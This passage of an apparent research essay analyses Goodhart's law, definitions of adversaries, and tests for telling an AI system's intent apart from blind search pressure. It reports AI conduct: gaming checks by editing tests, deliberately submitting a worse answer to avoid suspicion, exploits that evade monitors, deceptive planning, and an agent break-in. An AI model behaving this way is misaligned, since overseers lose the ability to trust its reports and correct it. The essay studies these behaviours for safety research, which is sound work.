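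In one of their examples, a British bank put each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it offline, but nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, kept his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. Accidental damage would hardly ever change the account number to another valid one and leave everything else intact, so ordinary use would not have exposed the flaw. Another protocol, published in 1982, used only three messages, but nobody noticed until 1994 that a person who received a message from Alice could then impersonate her to others.

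Like Satan's computer, a strong search can produce inputs that expose errors accidents almost never would. The two differ in timing, because the evolutionary program had no way to identify an inconvenient moment and so could not have saved its static for one.

### Adversaries as whatever finds the failures

Anderson and Needham describe their opponent mainly by its power to control the network and change messages at will. Modern cryptography leaves out the opponent's character altogether and defines an adversary as any efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. In one standard definition, the algorithm receives an encrypted message and has to guess which of two known texts it contains. The encryption is secure if no efficient algorithm guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time.

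Even blind guessing counts as an adversary under this definition, though a very weak one. A program that tries a billion billion random keys has about a 3 in 10^21 chance of hitting a particular 128-bit key. Whether the program is hostile doesn't matter, because the definition requires security against every efficient algorithm. A comparable standard for evaluators would be that no feasible search has more than a tiny chance of returning an exploit. Every search would then be an adversary, and the useful question would be how often it succeeds.

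The functional definition narrows this to processes that drive a system toward its failures. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates a main system's incentive and ability to exploit its helper, and we can use these ratings to judge how strongly a process drives a system toward failure. The incentive is high when the helper supplies the score that training optimizes, whether or not the main system wants anything. The ability depends on computing resources and on information about the helper, which ranges from a rough idea of how it works (*black box*) to query access (*gray box*) to its weights and code (*white box*).

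FAR AI says the adversary may in practice be a "relatively stupid optimization process" such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Gradient ascent on an image has white-box information and takes little compute. Evolution and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically have only gray-box access, since they use the evaluator's scores but not its gradient. FAR AI rates the incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback as high and the ability as medium. It rates the incentive as medium and the ability as low for tools that developers use only to audit a finished system. An audit still exerts some optimization pressure if developers use it to decide which training runs to abandon, much as researchers can overfit to a test set by reusing it.

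#### Preferring a weaker system

The 2024 forum post *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* proposes another functional test, under which a situation is adversarial if you would prefer the system to be less capable.

1. Developers rely on assumptions about training, for example that the system cannot learn a certain dangerous behavior from its data.
2. They train the most powerful learner they can.
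3. If an assumption is false, a more powerful learner is more likely to discover that or to learn something that follows from it.
4. The developers would then be better off with a weaker learner.

An earlier, shorter version, *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?*, gives the example of developers who delete dangerous information from the training data but may leave a gap whose shape lets a clever system work out what is missing. In both posts, the pressure comes from learning what is true, and a safety assumption is at risk only if it is false.

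The 2024 post illustrates this with an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. Some populations became less fertile, as one might have hoped, but in others the adults ate more eggs and larvae. The post says that evolution is "clearly not an adversary" here, since it doesn't know the experimenter exists, but the experimenter still got a result nobody had asked for.

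The test works well for search. Take the evaluator that overrates one candidate in a million. Someone who draws a few candidates should want to draw more, but someone who draws a million would have done better to stop sooner. So the same sampling procedure becomes adversarial only as it draws more candidates.

The test also gives some odd results. A commenter on the post pointed out that a nuclear reactor built on false assumptions can do great harm without understanding anything. Its owners would wish it were less powerful, so the test would count the reactor as an adversary. The post's author replied that the relevant assumptions are about the learning system itself. That excludes the reactor but adds a condition to the test. The test can also miss adversaries. A homeowner might prefer a more skilled burglar, who would pick the lock instead of breaking down the door, but both burglars are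 adversaries.

### How the definitions classify five processes

The table shows how each definition applies to a search or agent that faces a fixed evaluator. "Partly" means the process responds to the evaluator, but its payoff conflicts with the designer's only in some cases.

| Process | Intentional | Game-theoretic | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, keeping the top scorer | No | Barely: only the final choice depends on the scores | Weakly: a flaw becomes at most n times as likely |
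| Gradient ascent | No | Partly | Yes, if raising the score leads to flaws |
| Evolution | No | Partly | Yes, if flaws score well and mutations can reach them |
| Policy trained on approval | Depends on whether it represents the conflict with users' interests | Partly: training responds to raters, but the finished policy may not | Yes, if misleading people raises approval |
| Scheming agent | Yes | Mostly: its aim W conflicts with V, but rarely on everything | Yes once it acts, but not while it is behaving well |

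The definitions differ most on gradient ascent and evolution. The intentional definition excludes both, which matches ordinary language but is a poor guide to what an evaluator must withstand. Someone who prepared only for hostile agents would have seen no reason to check Cheney's physics simulator for exploits before evolving robots in it. Whether a system counts as an adversary under this definition also depends on how a modeler describes the system, as the installation agent shows.

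People who define an adversary by its intent disagree about systems trained on user approval. The chatbot that lied about bookings had learned to do whatever users rewarded, and nobody has established that it represented users' interests separately from their ratings. That question may matter less for legal responsibility, since some laws also cover unintended harm.

The game-theoretic definition's weakness is that it requires opposed payoffs. If the opposition has to be complete, even a scheming agent may not qualify, because it and its overseers would both want the electricity to stay on. If partial opposition is enough, a customer haggling over the price of a car is an adversary. Of the three definitions, this one still best shows why the frequency of flaws in ordinary use is a bad estimate of risk, because it makes explicit how the search responds to the evaluator.

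The functional definition is both too broad and too narrow. It counts a tester whom the designer hires to find exploits, and the gradient step in adversarial training, because both drive the evaluator toward its failures, even though both help the designer. It would also count rain that leaks through the holes in a roof. But it misses the most dangerous adversary in the table, a scheming agent that is waiting for deployment, because that agent produces no failures while it waits. The definition could include this agent by counting the failures it would cause later, but predicting those requires knowing the agent's aims, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

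The choice of definition determines what the fifth premise adds to the argument. Under the functional definition, the premise follows from the first four because a search that selects flawed candidates is driving the evaluator toward its failures. Calling the search adversarial therefore adds no new fact. Under the game-theoretic definition, the premise holds only where more search pressure raises the score and lowers the true value. Under the intentional definition, it is false for blind search, even when the search returns the same file an attacker would have submitted.

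## Whether extremal and adversarial Goodhart are the same thing

The failure counts as extremal Goodhart if a blind search finds the peacock static, and as adversarial Goodhart if an attacker submits the same file. The flaw is the same in both cases, which raises the question of why it needs two names.

### How the link fails and who applies the pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant say that an adversary does its damage through the other three mechanisms. Manheim went further in a 2019 reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post that criticized the four categories. He said that every failure involving several agents is really a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

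The four names therefore answer two questions. "Regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how the link between score and value fails, while "adversarial" describes who applies the pressure. Each mechanism can occur with or without an adversary:

| How the link fails | No rival aim | An agent with a rival aim |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A search keeps a candidate that scored well by luck | An opponent supplies the candidates with the noisiest scores |
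| Extremal | Evolution finds static that AlexNet labels a peacock | Someone submits the static to get past an image filter |
| Causal | An evolved program deletes the answer files and gets full marks | People breed cobras to collect a bounty |

The noisy-score opponent comes from *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), where some candidates have much noisier scores than others and the opponent can see which. Suppose a search picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates whose true values have a standard deviation of 1. If the noise in their scores also has a standard deviation of 1, the winner's true value averages about 2.3. If the opponent supplies only candidates whose noise has a standard deviation of 10, that average falls to about 0.3. The opponent causes this loss through ordinary noise in the scores.

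Manheim and Garrabrant name a subtler model after Campbell's law, the observation that people corrupt a social indicator once others use it to make decisions. A regulator selects states of the world by a score U = V + X, where X is an error. An agent with its own aim W sees this and first narrows the states to those where W × X is large.

Suppose V, X and W are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The agent removes every state where W and X have opposite signs. W still averages zero among the remaining states, so the agent has gained nothing yet. The regulator then picks the highest U, which requires X = +1, and every remaining state with X = +1 also has W = +1. The regulator's own selection has given the agent what it wanted. (Manheim and Garrabrant say that W × X is uncorrelated with W beforehand, which is true only if X averages zero.)

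The regulator loses nothing in this small example, because the chosen state has V = +1 with or without the agent. The agent does harm if W conflicts with V, or if its selection makes the errors larger, as it would if X were normally distributed.

The mechanisms can be hard to tell apart. Demski and Garrabrant discuss *wireheading*, in which an AI system takes control of its own reward signal. They suggest it could be extremal, because the highest-scoring actions are so unlike typical ones, or causal, because the intervention breaks a correlation. They leave open whether it is a fifth type.

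### The cobra model without a rival aim

Manheim and Garrabrant also model what happens when a regulator pays an agent to raise the score. The agent starts with a goal of its own, W, and after the payment it pursues

W + U.

In a *normal cobra effect*, the agent finds and changes a cause of the score that the regulator had ignored, as the cobra breeders did. In a *non-causal cobra effect*, the agent only selects among states, and its selection produces an extremal failure or worsens a regressional one.

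If W is zero, the agent maximizes only the score U and has no rival aim. It can still do damage. In the non-causal version, it selects the states with the highest scores, and if the score no longer tracks value in those states, the failure is extremal.

The causal version also still works after the change. If a day of hunting yields two dead cobras and a day of breeding yields ten, someone who cared only about the number of dead cobras would breed cobras. The standard example of adversarial Goodhart therefore doesn't require anyone to want something other than a high score.

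When W is zero, the only thing adversarial about the case is that someone other than the regulator does the selecting. If the regulator searched for the highest U and got a bad result, the failure would be extremal, but under the cobra model the same result would count as adversarial if the regulator had hired a contractor to run the search. This is a good reason not to define adversarial Goodhart by the number of parties alone.

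### The case for merging them

Garrabrant, who introduced the four categories, also made one of the best arguments for playing down the difference between extremal and adversarial Goodhart. *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) argues that any optimization, hostile or not, greatly magnifies small probabilities and small errors.

A tiny error in the target can decide what a strong search returns. Suppose someone draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, they keep the largest number about 51% of the time and the smallest about 49% of the time. With 10,000 draws, they keep the largest in all but about one case in a billion. Changing the target to 0.501 reverses these odds, so a shift of 0.002 hardly affects the search with ten draws but almost always moves the result of the search with 10,000 draws to the opposite end of the range.

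However, strong search can pick a completely different candidate from the best one without picking a much worse one. Suppose the candidates are numbers between 0 and 1, the score U is the distance from 0.499, and the true value V is the distance from 0.501. Strong search picks a number near 1, with a true value of about 0.499, when the best available is about 0.501. In general, if the score is never wrong by more than e, the highest scorer is at most 2e worse than the best candidate. Strong search can therefore turn a small *average* error into a large loss only if the error is large for some candidates.

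MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, makes a similar argument about computer security. A security professional imagines a program that takes one-kilobyte inputs and misbehaves on 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible ones. Trying a billion random inputs per second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understood the program might. The professional adds that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part."

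The dialogue advises relying on fewer assumptions instead of trying to guess every attack. For example, a programmer who fears theft might hide the password file, but one with what the dialogue calls a *security mindset* stores only a one-way hash of each password, so the system stays fairly safe even if someone reads the file. For AI, the dialogue recommends never running a search that would hurt people if it found something. This is sensible whether or not the search has hostile aims.

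The kilobyte example is weaker support for treating extremal and adversarial Goodhart as the same thing. A search that tried random inputs and kept the highest scorer would be optimizing, but it would never find a bad input either. The attacker finds one by understanding the program. A search without that understanding could find one only if the scores guided it toward the flaw.

Some recent work on language models describes ordinary training in terms of attack. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests process reward models, which score the steps of a model's reasoning, under three increasing levels of "adversarial pressure": generic changes to the text, gradient search and reinforcement learning. The highest level, reinforcement learning, is an ordinary training method. Models trained this way reached nearly perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*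 (2026) describes the same kind of failure without an adversary. In its account, strong optimization moves a model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, define adversarial Goodhart as occurring when an optimizer actively exploits the gap between the score and the true objective. They say the training signal itself acts as the adversary when training on human approval makes a chatbot too agreeable.

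This definition is too loose to separate the categories. Belenky and colleagues classify some cheating by coding agents as adversarial, such as reading a test's source code to extract the expected answers. They classify solutions that pass the tests without doing the work as extremal. Both exploit a gap between the tests and the task, but only the first involves studying the evaluator, which is the more useful distinction. The agents in these examples were following instructions to cheat, so neither behavior is evidence of a rival aim.

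### The case for keeping them apart

Garrabrant's original model of adversarial Goodhart, from 2017, requires an agent with a rival aim W that competes with V for the same resources. The agent knows that someone is using U to select for V, which gives it a reason to make high scores on U coincide with high W instead. A blind search, however strong, has neither the aim nor the knowledge. Manheim also emphasizes knowledge, describing an opponent who uses a model of the victim to pick cases that the victim will misjudge.

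Gao and colleagues relied on this distinction to interpret their overoptimization curves. To them, adversarial Goodhart means that a model actively manipulates the evaluator, and they expected none from models as weak as theirs. They warn that their scaling laws may break down once models become capable of such manipulation. This warning would make little sense if extremal and adversarial Goodhart were the same, because the models in the experiment already showed extremal Goodhart.

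The warning also applies to a remedy they analyze, in which developers divide a reinforcement learning run into k equal stages and retrain the reward model on fresh judgments at each one. Gao and colleagues calculate that this would raise the final true value by βd log k, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and β measures how quickly overoptimization sets in. The calculation assumes that β stays the same at every stage. That assumption would fail if an agent behaved well until the last stage and then manipulated the evaluator, a strategy that a blind search cannot plan.

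Demski and Garrabrant expect the four failures to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization gets stronger. Fixing the early failures therefore does not rule out later ones. They argue that adversarial failures are especially hard to observe under weak optimization because an adversary has a reason to behave well until testing is over, and because a search may have to be powerful before it produces an adversary at all.

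The categories can also require different defenses. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim treats regressional and extremal failures as mistakes that developers should be able to avoid. Developers can limit how strongly a system optimizes a fixed score and check its results independently before it moves far from familiar cases. Manheim argues elsewhere that limiting optimization does not effectively defend against agents that exploit the system. For example, a quantilizer's guarantee gives very little protection if an adversary can fill its base distribution with harmful actions.

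### Whether the adversarial category is too broad

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad, and that it is the only one defined in terms of agents, while at least the regressional and extremal categories are defined statistically. This difference makes it hard to prove that the categories are distinct or that the list is complete. The post largely accepts the mismatch, because no single formal definition seems to cover everything people call Goodhart's law.

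The objection about breadth still has merit. The post proposes to divide the cases where someone delegates a task to an agent with its own goal, but one of its examples doesn't require a rival aim. A researcher was training a program to navigate a room, and the episode ended without penalty if the program left. Negative rewards were common inside the room and positive ones hard to get, so the program learned to leave at once and finish with a score of zero, which was the best it had found.

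A failure can also involve several agents without any of them being hostile. Manheim includes *accidental steering*, in which several agents together cause a failure that at least one of them did not anticipate. In one case, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until they had raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

A narrower definition would avoid much of this by reserving "adversarial" for agents that use what they know about the evaluator to pursue a rival aim, and by describing the mechanism separately. The attacker's peacock static would then be both extremal and adversarial, while the evolutionary program's would be only extremal. Extremal and adversarial Goodhart would be different categories that can overlap.

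### Three plans

A small example shows why the rival aim can matter even when the evaluator and its flaws stay the same. Suppose there are three possible plans:

| Plan | Score U | True value V | Rival aim W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Glitch | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Trap | 9 | −50 | 10 |

A search over all three plans picks the glitch, because it has the highest score. The designer gets a value of 1 instead of 8.

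Suppose an adversary with aim W decides which plans the evaluator sees. The adversary leaves out the glitch, which would beat the trap, and submits the other two plans. The evaluator picks the trap, which scores 9 against the honest plan's 8, and the loss is now 58. The trap only had to outscore the plan submitted with it.

The trap wins only because of both the adversary's aim and its control over the proposals. If someone else could add the glitch to the list, it would outscore the trap. If the party choosing the proposals wanted only a high score, it would submit the glitch itself.

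The formula from the cobra model gives the same result. An agent that pursues W + U rates the trap at 19, the glitch at 10 and the honest plan at 8, so it prefers the trap. With W set to zero, it prefers the glitch. Under a stronger incentive, the agent pursues W + kU, with k greater than 1. Once k exceeds 10, it switches from the trap to the glitch, because k times the glitch's extra point of score outweighs the trap's 10 points of W. This switch reduces the designer's loss from 58 to 7, but no increase in k would make the agent choose the honest plan.

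The sizes of these losses depend on the numbers in the table, so they do not show that adversaries always do more harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case in which value falls without limit involves no adversary. If the trap scored 11 instead of 9, the blind search would pick it too and lose the same 58 points.

Repairing the glitch could have the same effect. If the designer corrected its score to 1 and reran the search, the trap would score highest. So if a blind search has returned only mildly bad plans so far, that is weak evidence that the evaluator's other flaws are mild.

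## What intent adds to search pressure

A designer who receives the trap in the three-plan example can't tell from the plan whether an adversary held back the glitch or a blind search returned the trap after someone repaired the glitch. If the designer then repairs the trap's score too, a blind search will do nothing until somebody reruns it, but an agent with a rival aim may have its next exploit ready.

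Here, an agent has *intent* if it has a model of the evaluator and chooses its actions by predicting how the evaluator will react. This definition is looser than the formal ones, and it covers agents that only want a high score as well as agents that are scheming. To distinguish intent from search pressure alone, we have to change something and observe the response.

### Six observations

| Observation | Blind search | Agent with intent |
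|---|---|---|
| Accepts a lower score now for a later gain | Mostly when the gain counts toward what the search maximizes | Also when the gain comes afterwards or elsewhere |
| Uses knowledge of the evaluator that never came through the score | No | Yes, if it has any |
| Adapts to a repair before retraining | No | Yes, once it learns of the repair |
| Carries the exploit to a new evaluator | Only if the new evaluator shares the flaw | Can also switch to an exploit that suits the new evaluator |
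| Conceals the exploit | Only in ways that past selection favored | Also from overseers it has never met |
| Chooses the exploit that serves a further goal | Only by coincidence | Yes, even if another exploit scores higher |

Blind procedures can accept a lower score, even though doing so looks like the clearest sign of planning. Some search methods randomly accept worse candidates to avoid getting stuck. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes a total that includes later rewards. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, ten points five steps away are worth 5.9 points now, so training favors a policy that gives up five points now to get them.

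The observation means more when the gain lies outside that total. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic documented while testing its Claude Mythos model. After gaining unauthorized access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Selecting for the score on that task would not produce this behavior, but earlier training that penalized suspicious answers might.

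A system may find a flaw in the evaluator sooner if it knows about the flaw from a source other than the score. Suppose a system without that knowledge would have a one-in-a-million chance of submitting the flaw on its first attempt. An observer thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the system knows about the flaw, and assumes it would use the flaw if it did. If the system then submits the flaw on its first attempt, the odds that it knew are about 1,000 to 1. But this knowledge doesn't establish intent, because a language model trained on millions of programs may reproduce a trick that was common in them without predicting anything about the current evaluator.

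Repairing the evaluator is probably the easiest of these tests to run. If somebody blocked the peacock static, the saved file would stop working. Højmark and colleagues describe how a model with intent might instead work hard to pass certain tests, then put its effort elsewhere as soon as a cue suggested that those tests no longer counted. The repair has to be new, though, because a system trained on both versions of an evaluator may have learned a separate response to each.

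An exploit that also works on a new evaluator is, alone, only weak evidence of intent. Many of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved to fool one network also fooled another, and images have no intent. The evidence would be stronger if the new evaluator lacked the old flaw and the system exploited a different one on its first attempt.

Concealment is just as easy to misread. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalizing the exploits a monitor detects can train a model to use exploits the monitor misses. Suppose 99% of a model's exploits are crude and 1% are subtle, and the monitor catches 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If each round of training keeps only the exploits the monitor misses, the subtle share rises to 8% after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. This shift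 doesn't require any part of the model to represent the monitor.

In the three-plan example, an agent with a rival aim prefers the trap to the higher-scoring glitch. That choice is evidence of a further goal only if the agent could have submitted the glitch and knew it would score higher. Chance correlations can also make an agent appear to have a goal. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple policy that picked one of 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. One trait earned no reward itself but correlated with the quality that did. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. An exploit that happens to serve some goal W could spread in the same way.

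### Digital organisms that seemed to scheme

Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped replicating when they read the test's input numbers, fit half of the list. They accepted a low replication rate in the test for a gain in the main environment, hid from the test how fast they could replicate, and served what looks like a further goal, reproduction. Someone who had observed only these three things could reasonably have concluded that the organisms were scheming.

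The other three observations support the opposite conclusion. All the information the organisms carried about the test had come from selection. When Ofria changed the test's inputs, the organisms already alive had no way to work out a new response. New tricks appeared only through more mutation and selection. The randomized test was in effect a new evaluator, and the old trick did not work on it.

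Selection can produce a fixed response to any situation that came up often enough, including responses that look like foresight or secrecy. Each observation is therefore stronger evidence of intent when the situation is less like anything in the system's past. Ofria could trace the history of short programs, but it is much harder to know which situations are new to a language model trained on much of the internet and then on a huge number of tasks.

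An agent with intent can also avoid detection. Højmark and colleagues report that when users and a grader preferred different code, GPT-5.5 took the conflict for a test and wrote what users would like. A scheming agent that recognized an experiment could likewise decline to adapt to a repair, so a negative result is weaker evidence about a more capable system.

### How training turns search pressure into aims

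A blind search can produce an agent with intent if intent raises the score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. For example, a program learned to play a boat-racing video game by driving in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of a reward. *Reward-seeking* means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on that.

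A reward-seeking model may notice that it could write the expected answers straight into its code, predict that a grader would catch this, and do the work properly instead. Unlike the boat, this model has intent, even though it exploits nothing. The danger is that its good behavior depends on it expecting a competent grader.

Training on many different tasks gives reward-seeking an advantage over narrow tricks. Suppose training lasts 100 rounds, and a strategy's weight grows by 10% in each round where it works. Each trick works in only one environment. Reward-seeking works in all of them but starts with a thousandth of the weight of each trick. With a single environment, both grow equally fast, so that ratio doesn't change. With ten environments used for ten rounds each, a trick grows for only ten rounds while reward-seeking grows for all 100, and reward-seeking ends up with about five times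 the weight of any one trick.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, makes this prediction within a more general mathematical framework for how training makes traits more or less common. For the same amount of compute, more varied training should favor strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. In that model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however rare it was at the start, and the variety required grows roughly as a power of that initial rarity.

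Doing what the developers intend also works across environments, so the variety of environments alone does not explain why reward-seeking would outcompete it. Flaws in the grader could explain this, because a competent reward-seeker can score higher than a model that does the intended task when the grader is wrong, and scores the same when the grader is right. The advantage may be small if flaws are rare or if reasoning about the grader often leads to mistakes.

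This process could also favor aims other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related motivations just as seriously, and that they carry different risks. A scheming agent that scored well only to keep its developers from modifying it would do as well in training as one that sought reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

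Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking without relying on a model's account of its own reasons. They define it as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their method changes those beliefs and checks whether the behavior follows:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about an imaginary world where the grader rewards one thing and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite.
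2. Train a copy of the model to predict the text of these documents, which never show an AI system acting on the preferences.
3. Train a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

An earlier version failed because it described only one party's preference. Models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so a model that adopted the grader's preferred coding style might have been trying to please users. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences removes that explanation.

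The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please, respectively, the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, though the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Most comparisons concerned trivial style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, while its choices between the other parties changed little, so training had done more than make it generally responsive to documents.

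The most striking result came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the work. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
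|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the extra training, the late model had broken the promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents mattered mainly when they described a grader that rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

Rewarding a narrow exploit seems to strengthen the broader tendency. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The documents never mentioned this exploit, but on one point of style, the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

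The documents carried no reward, so this is close to a direct test of whether a system uses knowledge that never came through the score. A policy that had only learned to break promises whenever doing so raised its reward would have kept breaking them in both conditions. The result therefore supports intent in the loose sense. It doesn't show that the model has a rival aim, because the method can't distinguish a model that seeks reward as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

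The evidence for a rise during training also comes from a single run of one model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the rise with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it. Olmo 3's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get reliable results and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

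In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Meinke thinks reward-seeking was behind the break-in, reasoning that training had surely never rewarded such an act directly.

### Deception without a deceptive component

A reward-seeking model may at least reason about graders where a monitor can see it, but Nate Soares describes a problem called *deep deceptiveness*, in which deception needs no recognizably deceptive thought. Suppose developers penalize an AI system in training whenever it thinks about deceiving its operators. Misleading them may still help the system reach its goal. A good general problem-solver is good at finding and using helpful facts of every kind, including this one, so it can reach a deceptive plan the same way it reaches any other plan.

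Suppose a system needs approval for an experiment and searches for the shortest chain of steps that ends in approval. Reporting all the results would lead to a long review, so the search returns a chain in which the system reports only the good ones. The system never compares what the operators would believe with the truth, so a monitor looking for thoughts about deception would find nothing.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* connects this to Ofria's organisms. Selection against deceptive thoughts can leave deception that doesn't involve such thoughts, just as the replication test left organisms that replicated quickly outside it. The essay suggests that oversight would have to assess what a plan would cause in the world, which is much harder than scanning for suspicious reasoning.

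Soares's system, however, looks quite unlike the organisms on the six observations. It could accept a temporary loss if it searched far enough ahead. It could use anything it knew about the operators, replan when they changed their procedures, and find a different route past a different reviewer. Its plan withholds information and serves its own goal. It could therefore fit the whole list without any thought that a monitor would label deceptive. The list is a way to detect planning that takes the evaluator into account, whatever form that planning takes inside the system.

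Some people would not call the approval plan deception. Under the traditional definition given in *AI deception*, a deceiver must intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A system that never represented the operators' belief might not meet this definition, even though the operators would be just as badly informed.

Soares's argument is a thought experiment, and it depends on the system having a goal that deception would serve. If the system also cared whether its operators had accurate beliefs, the same general ability would help it notice and reject plans that misled them. But training a system to care about that is hard. Developers can penalize only the deception they recognize, and the system would have to generalize from those cases to everything else that leaves people with false beliefs. It might instead learn to avoid only the kinds of deception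 that were penalized.
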